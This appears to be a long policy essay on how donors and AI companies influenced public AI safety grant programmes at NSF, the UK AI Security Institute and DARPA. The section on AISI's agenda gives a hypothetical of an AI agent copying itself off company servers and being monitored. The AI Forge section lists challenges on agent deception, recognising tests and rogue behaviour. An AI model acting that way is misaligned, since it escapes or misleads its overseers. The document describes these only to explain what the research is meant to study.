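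Applicants had one public opportunity to ask about the call. *Webinar on NSF Proposal Solicitation* (Hunter, 2023) announced an hour-long session for 5 April 2023, about seven weeks before the first deadline but after the wording was fixed.

| Stage | What is documented | What can only be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the topic | A year of talks; Hendrycks's view that the donor's support was "essential" | The donor affected whether and when NSF ran the programme; who proposed it is unknown |
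| Writing the scope | NSF published the text and referred to "joint goals" | Some phrases came from alignment research; the compulsory sections and the exclusion of security came from NSF |
| Setting the budget | $20 million in total; a recorded private gift of $5 million | The gift drew in some public money that would have gone to other subjects |
| Reviewing proposals | Partners observed and read the papers | Officers or reviewers may have kept the partners' interests in mind |
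| Choosing the awards | NSF decided | No sign of donor influence |
| Reporting | Partners received the reports | The reports helped the donor to choose its own later grants |

Open Philanthropy's influence was probably greatest at the beginning and declined from there. How literally Hendrycks meant the word "essential" is uncertain. He was thanking a funder in public, so he may have been speaking generously and meant only that the programme would have been smaller without the gift. If he meant it literally, NSF would have spent none of its $15 million on this programme without Open Philanthropy.

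Even then, the donor would not have redirected the full $15 million. Researchers in control and verification competed for NSF money under other headings, and some would have received it for similar work. If a third of the $15 million would have gone to comparable projects anyway, the gift redirected $10 million, or two public dollars for each private one. Nobody outside NSF knows the true fraction, and officials there might have to guess.

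The evidence for agenda capture is therefore mixed. Open Philanthropy very likely helped to put machine learning safety on NSF's list of programmes earlier than the agency would have done alone, and most of the money that followed was public. But the research NSF asked for looks much more like its own earlier work on verification than like Open Philanthropy's account of the danger. Open Philanthropy therefore got poor value for its $5 million if it wanted to impose its beliefs, but good value if it mainly wanted American universities to treat AI safety as a normal subject, as some supporters of the 2022 campaign did. That value included the acknowledgement that NSF required in every grantee's publications.

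## The British Alignment Project and who shapes it

AISI opened the Alignment Project to applicants on 30 July 2025, almost two and a half years after NSF published its call. Researchers anywhere in the world could apply for between £50,000 and £1 million from a £15 million fund. The American programme's private money came from one family's fortune, whereas ten public bodies, companies, investors and charities backed the British programme at its launch, and sixteen did by February 2026. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, which sell the kind of system that the grantees study. Critics of the American programme worried about a donor's philosophy, but the more natural worry in the British case is that companies might steer research on their own products.

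### One round of grants

AISI reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that it had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13. The government announced the awards in the press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* in February 2026, at the end of an AI summit in India. By then, new backers had added £12 million, bringing the fund to just over £27 million. If all of that went to the 60 projects, the average award was about £450,000, though part of it may be computing time rather than cash.

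AISI and the government both promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but it did not open. By August AISI had written on the Alignment Project's website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to run other academic grant schemes. It gave no reason there. The money may have run out. In February the government described the £27 million as now available, but AISI later described it as the sum awarded in the first round. If so, a second round would have needed new pledges from many backers at about the same time.

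### The sixteen backers

| Kind of backer | From the launch in July 2025 | Added by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and public bodies | AISI, Canadian AI Safety Institute, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency | Australian AI Safety Institute |
| Companies | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services | OpenAI (£5.6 million), Microsoft |
| Investors | Safe AI Fund | Sympatico Ventures |
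| Charities and grantmakers | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR, $1 million) | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy |

In their February announcements, AISI and the government gave a separate figure only for OpenAI, whose contribution is about a fifth of the total. The other £6.4 million of new money came from Microsoft and the remaining newcomers, perhaps with increases from earlier backers. Neither announcement gave the British government's own share, so readers cannot use them to calculate the ratio of public to private money, as they roughly can for NSF's programme.

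Some of the listed organisations overlap. CIFAR is a charity, but Canadian governments support it, and it runs the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reported that four Canadian projects would each receive up to $165,000 a year through that programme, so the two Canadian bodies' contributions may be partly the same money. Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer OpenAI's grant, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, and that may be its main role in the coalition.

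The £27 million was probably several separate budgets with a shared application process. Each successful applicant signs an agreement with whichever funder or funders are paying, and AISI warned in *How to apply* that other funders might set different terms from its own. A backer can therefore pursue its own remit inside the programme. All four of CIFAR's projects, for example, are Canadian, and three of the four lead researchers already held CIFAR chairs in AI. CIFAR's national remit is harmless, but a company could use the same arrangement.

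The coalition also affects how long projects can run. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, and six to 24 months for projects in the programme as a whole. A researcher who needed two years to prove a theorem was therefore more likely to depend on another backer.

### Ties to effective altruism

AISI and the government do not name Coefficient Giving among the backers. Some of its money could in principle reach the British programme through a pooled fund.

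The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has the clearest tie to effective altruism, through the career of its manager, JueYan Zhang. The pooled fund has raised more than $30 million to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* on Manifund, a website where donors pay for charitable projects. Zhang spent ten years "earning-to-give as a hedge fund manager", according to Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*. Earning to give means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary, an idea that effective altruists made popular. Zhang also advises Ambitious Impact, which helps people start charities, and recommends grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to his Manifund profile, he also sits on the board of Rethink Priorities and chairs the investment committee at Founders Pledge, both of which are close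 to the movement. Neither profile lists the fund's donors, so it is hard to say how much of its money comes from effective altruists.

Zhang is a modest donor but has several connections to AISI. From his Manifund account he paid $13,000 so that an American doctoral student could take a temporary role in AISI's parent department, and $3,000 in visa costs for a researcher joining AISI. Schmidt Sciences lists him on its AI team, which connects two backers that look separate. Founders Pledge, which is not a backer, made five grants in the first half of 2026 to strengthen public bodies that test AI systems. It argued that AISI and its counterparts need outside expertise to fulfil even their basic mandates.

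The evidence on the other private backers either points away from the movement or is too thin to judge. Mike McCormick, who runs Halcyon Futures, came from startups and venture capital and has worked on grants and investments in AI security since 2022, according to MATS's *Mike McCormick*. He is connected with a stream of MATS, a training scheme that Coefficient has funded, but this is weak evidence that he belongs to the movement. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup school Y Combinator, set up the Safe AI Fund, which makes initial investments of $100,000 in young companies (McKay, in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*). The movement's main website lists the fund among opportunities for entrepreneurs, under *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*, but this shows only that someone thought it might be useful to readers. In *How profits can drive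 AI safety*, Ralston gives a commercial reason for caring about the subject, arguing that safety and security "don’t need to be at odds with profit and progress". The government's announcement gives only the name of Sympatico Ventures, which is not enough to judge.

The only two backers with a documented link worth debating are therefore Zhang's fund and Anthropic, whose family and staff ties are ambiguous. This is a small presence compared with the American programme.

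### The research agenda

AISI published the research agenda as its own work. In *Our priority research areas*, it explained that some sections were more detailed because they covered subjects that "we or our collaborators" had worked on, and told applicants not to treat detail as a sign of importance. It also pointed them to lists of problems by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Only Anthropic is a backer, so AISI seems to have recommended these lists because they were the best known rather than to favour a sponsor. However, Anthropic was in the coalition when the agenda appeared and could have commented on it before publication. The agenda does not record whether it did.

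Projects must address either how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that "pose risks to our collective security", in AISI's words, or how to train systems that never attempt such actions. Work on the first question is called AI control, and it assumes that a system may be working against its owners. For example, if an AI agent might try to copy itself from a company's servers to an outside computer, researchers could limit its permissions or have another model monitor it. Work on the second question is alignment in the strict sense, which in this example would mean training the agent so that it never tries to copy itself.

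AISI sorted its questions by academic discipline and arranged them roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so that specialists could go straight to the relevant part. The disciplines include information theory, game theory, learning theory, cognitive science, cryptography and computational complexity, which is the study of what problems a computer can solve with limited time and memory. Computational complexity matters for alignment because people will want to check the work of systems more capable than themselves, and mathematicians have learned a lot about when a weak checker can catch a more powerful cheater. AISI said it wanted researchers who work on such proofs and may never have thought about AI safety.

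The agenda is openly about future systems. AISI describes them as "transformative", meaning more powerful than any that exist now, whereas NSF uses engineering terms. The programme gives some support to the complaint in Noema that AISI concentrates on hypothetical risks. A study of bias in hiring software would be hard to fit to either question, and AISI told one enquirer that data privacy was in scope only "if linked to AI safety and security risks". Some of the funded work does concern present systems, though, including a Canadian project on estimating how often language models fail in ways too rare for ordinary tests to catch.

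AISI's other grants are broader. *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund, which offered up to £200,000 a project for work on subjects such as cyber-attacks and misuse, and 20 projects on what happens when AI fails in hospitals, financial markets or energy grids. It mentions no private partners in either scheme. AISI was evidently willing to fund AI security research without donors, so they did not have to persuade it that the subject mattered. Private money may have changed the balance of AISI's funding, since the largest grants now went to the most forward-looking work.

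AISI also advertised the project on the AI Alignment Forum, in a post titled *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*. The forum is the kind of channel Ahmed and her co-authors describe. But AISI publicised the call on the government's general grants website and in an open webinar too, and the applicants came from 466 institutions, so they are hard to describe as one small community.

According to the UK AI Security Institute, seven advisers "guide the direction and research focus" of the project. They are the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Zico Kolter, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, the neuroscientist Marcelo Mattar, Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind and Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research. Lincoln and Goldwasser praised the project for seeking provable guarantees, and the agenda's theoretical slant matches their interests. None of the advisers has a listed post in AI ethics, law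 or the study of labour, and none is there to represent the public.

Two of the project's advisers have ties to organisations that back it or receive its grants. Kolter joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024, before the company became a backer. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants for a system meant to assess the reliability of information and show its reasoning. Bengio is among the most cited scientists in the field, and LawZero would be a strong candidate in any fair competition. AISI said that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of assessment, and it did not give the advisers a role in choosing awards. But its announcement named Bengio as LawZero's founder without mentioning that he also advised the project.

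### Who chooses the projects

AISI's own staff made the largest cut, rejecting about seven in every eight applications based on short forms that allowed 500 words for the problem and its solution. After staff checked that applicants were eligible, AISI researchers called Research Sponsors judged the proposals on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the quality of the team. A proposal had to pass on all five. The original timetable allowed one week for this stage, from 10 to 17 September 2025, but AISI set it before knowing that more than 800 applications would arrive, so the stage may have taken longer.

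Each shortlisted applicant then worked for three or four weeks with a Research Sponsor, who helped to clarify the aims, improve the methods and adjust the budget. This is unusual in public research funding, where officials normally keep their distance from competing applicants. It probably produced better proposals, especially from mathematicians and economists new to the subject, but it also gave AISI a chance to draw applicants towards its own view of the problem. To prevent what AISI called "advocacy bias", the sponsors could not sit on the panel that assessed the finished applications. That panel made recommendations to a Selection Board, which made the decisions, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

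The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* states that each funder "may review and score" applications by its own criteria before the final decisions. A company could apparently give a proposal a low mark because the subject did not interest it, or a high one because the result would be useful to its engineers. Applicants also had to let the funding partners process their data and run background checks, and the partners, like AISI, could remove an application that failed those checks. Private partners at NSF could only observe.

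The guidance does not specify the funders' criteria, how much their scores counted, or whether a low score from one backer could block a proposal that another wanted to fund. If each backer scored only the projects it might fund, this influence is fairly harmless, because a rejected applicant could still get money elsewhere. It would be much more serious if a company's scores affected how AISI spent public money.

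OpenAI says that its gift did not create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process", and only increased the number of vetted projects that could be funded. The dates support this. The agenda was public in July 2025 and full applications were due in October, four months before OpenAI announced its grant, so the company can hardly have shaped the call or the first cut. It is less certain that OpenAI had no say in which vetted projects its money funded. At the average grant size, its £5.6 million would fund about 12 projects. If AISI simply went further down a ranked list, OpenAI chose none of them, and its gift redirected no public money because the public bodies had already made their commitments. Anthropic and Amazon joined before the agenda was published, so the argument from dates does not apply to them.

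### When the companies under study help to pay

A company benefits from research that makes its products obey instructions, and might have paid for much of it anyway. When a government shares the cost, taxpayers may be paying for part of the company's product development. AISI's Challenge Fund guarded against this by asking for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". The Alignment Project's five criteria do not include this requirement, although applicants did have to justify their need for the money.

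One award shows how close the two purposes can be. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model step by step during training. Existing optimisers produce strong models, but researchers find it hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The new one follows a known probability distribution, so it may let people steer training towards well-behaved models. The project will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. Every company in the coalition would like that result whether or not it improved safety. The grant is still reasonable, because a method must work at scale to make real systems safer.

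A more serious danger is that some questions never get asked. Companies have little reason to pay for a study of whether they should be liable for accidents, or whether a certain kind of agent should be on sale. AISI did accept proposals on governance and policy if they fitted its priorities. It also asked applicants to consider how their work fitted "industry or regulatory needs", and a researcher whose findings were bad for the companies could appeal to regulatory needs. But both research questions are about how to make advanced systems safe, not whether anyone should build them. Gebru and Torres would say that the government has accepted the companies' premise. AISI might well have written the same questions without company money, since its own remit is technical.

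The rules on publication are looser than one would expect in a programme with commercial backers. AISI told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the funder and the type of project, and that they should ask before making results public. It had in mind mainly investors, who might want to protect commercial or sensitive information, and said that standard grant rules would generally apply elsewhere. If a researcher on an ordinary government grant found a way to make a company's chatbot hide its real reasoning from users, they would normally warn the company and then publish. If the company had funded the project, publication would depend on an agreement that outsiders may never see. AISI could easily have removed this doubt by promising that no backer could block publication.

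Universities and charities receive grants, but a company that applies may receive venture capital in exchange for a share of its ownership. The investor then profits if the research becomes a product. Grantees own what they invent, but they must give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. This could help a useful safety method spread quickly, but it could also, in principle, let a backer obtain the method cheaply.

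AISI depends on the companies for more than money. It advertises "priority access to top models" to attract staff, and some of its senior researchers came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An agency has reason to stay on good terms with a company when it tests the company's models, needs permission to do so early, and asks the company to support a grants programme. The conflict is smaller because OpenAI's gift goes to outside researchers rather than AISI's testers, and £5.6 million is not enough to make a government department obedient, so the access probably matters more than the money.

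### The reasons for the coalition, and its critics

AISI justifies the coalition by arguing that alignment research has been short of people, time, computing power and collaboration. The coalition supplies some of each. Grantees get access to Amazon's computers, which few universities could match, and advice from AISI's researchers. AISI also presents the range of backers as a sign of a "growing global consensus" that the problem is urgent. This argument is weaker, because companies may join for publicity or to be on good terms with a government.

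Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, justified the project by calling trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and saying that alignment research would tackle it. The press release also mentioned faster medical scans and new jobs, which have little to do with preventing catastrophe. The government therefore shares the companies' hope that people will use AI more, and neither has much reason to look for evidence that people should use it less. Of the private backers, a fund like Zhang's, which is concerned with catastrophe and sells nothing, may be one of the most likely to pay for research with unwelcome findings. In this case, Saunders-Hastings's point about powerful economic interests favours the kind of donor that critics of the American programme distrust.

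OpenAI argues that independent researchers are better placed than its own staff to explore abstract ideas, and that such work will be needed if today's methods stop working as systems improve. Much of the agenda is abstract work of this kind. A company that wanted quick help with its products would be unlikely to start with complexity theory, so the agenda is some evidence against commercial steering. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said that the hardest problems need "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". That independence depends on rules that AISI has so far left each funder to decide.

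Published criticism has mostly been about other things. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told Capacity in *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) that Britain should not depend too much on foreign technology companies that "exert undue influence" over how it governs national data. Civo competes with Amazon and Microsoft for customers, and grants for mathematics and economics put very little national data at risk. His point about dependence applies to the grantees' computing power, though, because Amazon provides some of it.

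Quinn asked in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI* how seriously the companies and the government were taking the project, since £27 million is "a rounding error" beside the trillions going into AI development. OpenAI was then close to a deal that would value it at $850 billion, and its gift was less than a thousandth of one per cent of that. A gift that small gives OpenAI little control over AISI, but for almost no money the company also received praise from the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, who called its support "invaluable".

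## Did the money change what researchers study?

AISI announced its 60 projects in February 2026, too recently to have changed what anyone studies. NSF's grantees have had longer, since the agency invited its first proposals in 2023. There seems to be no published comparison of their work with what they would have done without the grants, so the evidence is indirect.

### The projects NSF chose

NSF planned about nine awards in each round, but in the first it funded 11 projects for a total of $10.9 million, or about $1 million each. NSF described every project when it announced the awards, and the table sorts them by main subject. Reinforcement learning means training a system by trial and error with rewards.

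| Main subject | First-round projects | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and power systems | A monitor that can overrule home robots and self-driving cars (Princeton); power systems in rare events (Virginia Tech, Berkeley); adapting to unknown obstacles (Illinois, South Carolina); learning safely in unknown environments (Pennsylvania, Berkeley); stress tests for self-driving cars (Virginia) | 5 |
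| Reinforcement learning | Safety guarantees for systems that learn from rewards (Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State); the same with formal specifications (Pennsylvania) | 2 |
| Generative AI, including language models | Checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT (Harvard); verifying what such systems produce (UCLA, Illinois) | 2 |
| Formal verification | Safety assessment of autonomous systems (Nebraska-Lincoln, Augusta) | 1 |
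| Recognising unfamiliar data | Detecting inputs unlike the training data (Wisconsin–Madison) | 1 |
| Interpretability | None | 0 |

The boundaries between categories are loose. For example, the Nebraska and Augusta team tests its verification methods on small autonomous cars, according to Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*. However one sorts the projects, at least seven of the 11 concern machines that move or control something physical.

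Two or three of the projects resemble the research that interested the donors. The Harvard project is the closest, since it aims to guarantee that generative systems do not stray from their intended behaviour in the "near and long term". The UCLA and Illinois team also wants to align AI with human values, though it promises to reduce discrimination too, a goal the donors' critics would welcome. Wisconsin's work on unfamiliar data is a borderline case, because Hendrycks and his co-authors had listed monitoring as an unsolved problem, but almost any engineer would also consider it one.

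A private programme of similar size looks quite different. *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025) reports that Schmidt Sciences spread $10 million over 27 projects, and describes two of them. One measures how well AI agents can carry out complex cyberattacks, and the other builds a virtual environment for testing such agents. Neither involves a robot or a power grid. Projects like these would have struggled to qualify for NSF's call, which excluded research on securing systems against adversaries.

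University announcements from 2024 give a partial view of NSF's second round. Adams (2024), in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*, described an $800,000 award to Han Zhao and Tong Zhang of the University of Illinois, who want to measure automatically how often a language model invents facts or contradicts itself. They call one of their aims "alignment safety", by which they mean only that a model should serve its user's objectives and not mislead the user. Adams (2024), in *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks*, reported that a second Illinois team won $800,000 to make these networks safer. Graph neural networks learn from connected data such as financial transactions, and the team worries about fraudsters who change their habits to escape detection. Adams attributed the money to an "NSF AI-Safety program", which is probably the same programme, since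 the team's leader attended its 2025 workshop.

At Georgia Tech, Kyriakos Vamvoudakis received $400,000 to combine two kinds of reinforcement learning, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that does not, so that machines such as drones stay safe in high wind. He was already working on machines that learn and must not fail. Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* lists his other funding that year. The Army Research Office gave him $480,000 for work on decision-making by autonomous machines, continuing an earlier Army award, and the software company MathWorks made a gift for work on making reinforcement learning withstand attacks.

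His NSF abstract nevertheless follows the wording of the call closely. The version posted on CPS-VO, a website for engineers, as *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* opens by describing systems that are growing in size and acquiring new capabilities, followed by the need for them to be "robust to extreme events". NSF probably took the opening of its call from the 2021 paper by Hendrycks and his co-authors. If so, the language passed from safety researchers to a government agency and then to a control engineer in about three years. The engineer's research seems to have changed much less. One critic of the 2022 campaign had predicted this, though a single grant can't show how common it was.

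### What the grantees said about safety

When the programme's investigators met at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025, the organisers wanted the workshop to "broaden the scope" of the work, according to the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*.

Alur and colleagues, reporting on the discussions, wrote that safety was "less well-defined" for chatbots and for clinicians who receive treatment recommendations than for autonomous machines. An engineer can state that a small drone must never hit the ceiling, and can sometimes prove that it will not. Listing everything a chatbot must never say is much harder, because the same answer can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. This helps explain why so many of the first grants went to control and robotics. NSF wanted rigorous evidence that a system met a stated specification, and researchers in those fields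 already knew how to write such specifications.

The participants did not agree on a definition of safety. Some called a system safe if it stays within permitted states, others if it resists attackers, and others if its users can understand it. By the last definition, a model that gives a correct prediction for the wrong reasons is unsafe. The participants also wrote that moral concerns "are less studied, but should be central to a safety analysis". Most of the programme's critics in AI ethics would agree, but NSF had not required funded projects to address moral questions.

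Their main recommendation was to make safety an aim from the start of a system's design. They argued that industry gives safety less priority because it is hard to make money from, so government should fund academics to study it. Coefficient Giving makes the same market-failure argument, but these professors had a stake in it too, because they wanted more public grants.

The programme does seem to have changed who talked to whom. The investigators were mostly engineers and specialists in verification, so the organisers brought in people who work on language models and machine learning theory, which they thought were also critical to safety. Alur and colleagues cite 16 works, including a test of chatbots' defences co-written by Hendrycks and a proposal for "guaranteed safe AI" co-written by Bengio. But much of computer science was turning towards language models by then, with or without a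 grant. The participants proposed research on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that came out only in January 2025, too late for any funding call to have prompted the proposal.

### How much money it takes to change a scientist's direction

The programme's planned $10 million a year was about 0.12% of NSF's total budget. If AI research received 5% to 10% of that budget, an assumption made only to give a sense of scale, the programme was 1.2% to 2.4% of NSF's AI spending. That could support perhaps a few dozen professors and their students, but it is very little money for redirecting a field in which companies were spending billions.

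The best evidence on what it costs to redirect scientists comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research, which sometimes issues calls that set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. He measured how closely each call matched a scientist's earlier publications, using an algorithm that compares texts and gives more weight to rare shared topics. Scientists were more likely to apply when the topic was close to their own work and when more money was available. He compared the strength of the two effects to estimate how much extra money would make up for a less familiar topic, allowing for the number of rivals each scientist could expect.

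Changing what scientists studied took a lot of money. Shifting a scientist's research by one standard deviation, which Myers considers a small difference, took about a fourfold increase in funding. An early abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. For a virologist who had just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, one standard deviation was roughly the difference between moving on to a dengue vaccine and moving on to a vaccine for a monkey relative of HIV. Myers (2019) estimated in *Scientist led or mission oriented* that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%, more than any of NIH's common grants provides.

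Myers also tested whether winning a grant changed what scientists did afterwards. Because winners may be better scientists than losers, he compared applicants whose proposals were of equal quality but whose chances differed due to unrelated budget limits at NIH. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

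At the medical price, NSF's $20 million would pay for a 30% change by five scientists. Even the programme's largest awards were $1.5 million, often split among several professors, which is far below the $4 million per scientist that this implies. But the medical price probably doesn't apply well to AI. In the appendix to his article, Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical equipment can cost more than $100,000, so a new topic may require a new laboratory, whereas a computer scientist can often use the same machines for a different problem. His estimates are also for scientists who have already published, while much of a university grant pays students who have not yet specialised.

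His finding about who applies is easier to carry over. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reported that the effect of a topic match in the closest 1% was roughly 100 times the effect of one at the 80th percentile. On that evidence, NSF's choice of required sections mattered more than the size of its budget. Specialists in control and verification already wrote about environmental assumptions and specifications, so they were the most likely to apply, and they won most of the grants. The donors' money would then have paid people to continue in a direction they had already chosen.

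Myers found that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because it attracts more productive scientists. A donor who wanted good work on reliable machines might therefore be satisfied even if hardly anyone changed research topic.

The donors' part in the call also has a parallel at NIH. NIH staff told Myers that they wrote targeted calls to fill gaps in what they already funded, and that Congress also requested topics, often after lobbying by disease groups. Yet they seldom wrote a call on one requested topic alone. When Congress asked for research on Zika, NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call about dangerous pathogens. Something similar may have happened at NSF, with the donors' interest in unsafe AI leading to a call about any machine that learns. An agency can thus take up a subject an outsider suggests without adopting the outsider's view of it.

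Myers was surprised that hardly any major agency pays scientists simply to change their focus. The AI donors pay for this outside government. The MATS scheme trains people at the start of their careers, and the institute that Coefficient funded in 2026 is meant to draw in mathematicians. If Myers is right about established scientists, such schemes probably do more than a shared call to change who studies alignment.

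### Whether ethics and safety are separate fields

Critics who say donors pulled attention away from present harms would expect two literatures with different subjects and different sources of money. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the subjects of 1,770 papers on AI ethics and 1,780 on AI safety, collected up to July 2025. They used software to group titles and abstracts by terms that occur together, then classified risks and proposed remedies by hand. The ethics papers dealt mostly with injustice and tangible harm, while the safety papers focused on anticipating risks from future AI capabilities. The two groups shared many concerns, including transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

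The way Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose papers made some separation between safety and ethics research almost certain. They took the ethics papers from the two largest conferences in that field. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took 383 of the safety papers from an earlier review and the other 1,397 largely from a list of laboratories and individual researchers, including Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and AISI. People chosen from different communities will usually write about different things. The overlap is more informative than the separation because this selection made overlap less likely.

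The map also leaves out papers about particular uses of AI, and safe AI for electrical grids is given as an example. By that rule, Virginia Tech's research on power systems, which NSF and Open Philanthropy funded as safety research, would not count as AI safety. The papers the map counts as safety research are therefore closer to the donors' direct interests than to the programme they funded with NSF.

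Funding might explain the separation, but the analysis cannot show this because it covers titles and abstracts, not funding acknowledgements. The list of safety laboratories includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which have their own money, so philanthropy can't be the whole explanation. Agencies also divide the subjects. NSF funded fairness research with Amazon and safety research with Open Philanthropy, in separate programmes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this arrangement "compartmentalized coexistence", in which communities share an institution and divide the work without examining where their problems meet. A researcher who wanted to study how a biased medical model fails on unfamiliar patients would have had to choose whether to emphasise fairness or safety.

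### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

A better test of the donors' influence is whether a government with no liking for them still wants the research. In July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which recommended a DARPA programme "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". NSF and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit (now called CAISSI), were to be partners. David Sacks, a critic of the "Doomer Industrial Complex", was the administration's AI czar at the time and is unlikely to have approved the subject to please Dustin Moskovitz.

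The resulting programme, AI Forge, has 15 research challenges, five for each of the three subjects, according to DARPA's guide for university teams, *AI Forge* (2026). DARPA said it drew on the Action Plan, conversations with the plan's authors and a workshop in January 2026. Eight leading AI companies attended the workshop, along with the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA planned projects of $750,000 to $3 million, lasting up to a year, according to Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026). Neither DARPA nor NSF names a philanthropic donor as a partner.

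| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (2023) | AI Forge (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Private donors named as partners | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | None |
| Outsiders involved before the call | A year of negotiation, with unnamed participants | Eight AI companies |
| Interpretability | Useful "in some instances" | One of three main subjects |
| Deliberate attacks | Excluded | One of three main subjects |
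| Systems whose goals differ from their operators' | One example of undesirable behaviour | Several of the challenges on control |
| Main purpose | Evidence that systems meet a safety specification | Reliable and secure AI for national security |

DARPA's programme, which has no donors, is in some ways closer to alignment research than the one the donors funded. DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is nearly the usual definition of alignment. It wants researchers to prevent goal misgeneralisation, in which a system performs well in training and then pursues the wrong aim in a new situation. It also wants secure enclosures for agents that "may not be inherently trustworthy", tests for deception, and evaluations that still work when an agent has learned it is being tested. One challenge covers what to do if an AI scientist "exhibits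 rogue behavior". By a rough count, six of the 15 challenges would fit into AISI's alignment agenda with little change.

There are good reasons to think this agenda does not depend on the donors. DARPA had been funding related research since 2017, and an army has obvious reasons to want weapons that obey orders and cannot be tricked. Much of the guide also has little to do with the donors' fears. DARPA wants control that does not slow a mission and AI that keeps learning in the field, and it holds that the benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks. Someone worried mainly about losing control of advanced AI might want to debate that position before funding work that depends on it. The first purpose NSF gives for AI Forge is progress towards more reliable AI in high-stakes settings, and NSF expects the research to speed up adoption by industry and federal agencies.

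But the vocabulary of deception, misaligned goals and oversight that scales with a system's ability mostly comes from alignment research, which Open Philanthropy had been funding since 2015. That vocabulary could have reached DARPA through published papers, officials who had read them, or the eight companies. Berger says that some of the largest companies employ former fellows of MATS, which Coefficient has funded, as safety staff. If any of them helped to write their employers' contributions to the January workshop, the donors influenced AI Forge without funding it. In June 2026 the programme's request for information from universities was also posted as *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI. The post shows only that somebody wanted the forum's readers to know about the request, since each university had to submit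 one response with a senior officer's approval.

Both explanations could be true, since donors may have developed the subject and officials may now want it for their own reasons. This is close to Reich's hope that government will take over what foundations have tried, although the trial had not shown that the research makes AI safer. Critics could reply that founders still influence an agenda after they have gone. DARPA's list does not cover surveillance of the public or whether the armed forces should use such systems, though DARPA does want AI to respect privacy boundaries.

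The political test is also weaker than it looks. Singer dates the administration's quarrel with effective altruism from July 2026, a year after the Action Plan and a month after DARPA's request for information. Sacks may have disliked the movement earlier, but there was not yet a campaign against it that would have made its research topics embarrassing. AI Forge had also produced no research by late August 2026, when GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. So far AI Forge is evidence of what officials ask for, and the 2023 call suggests that researchers may respond with work they were already doing.

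### The records that would decide it

Myers's method could be applied to NSF's programme almost unchanged, because NSF holds the reviewers' assessments of rejected proposals as well as successful ones. Someone with access to them could compare the later papers of applicants who narrowly won with those of applicants who narrowly lost. If the winners moved towards the call's subjects and stayed there after their grants ended, the money changed their research. If both groups published similar work, the programme mainly funded people who were already interested. The programme has probably funded only about 20 projects, so only a large difference would be visible. If the effects last as long as they did at NIH, nobody will be able to tell before 2028 whether they have faded.

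A cheaper study would use public records. NSF's award database should list every second-round award, many with the prefix "SLES" in the title. NSF suggested wording for thanking the donors, so a researcher could find the resulting papers and compare them with what the same professors wrote before 2023. The comparison would show whether the professors changed subject, but not what they would have done without a grant.

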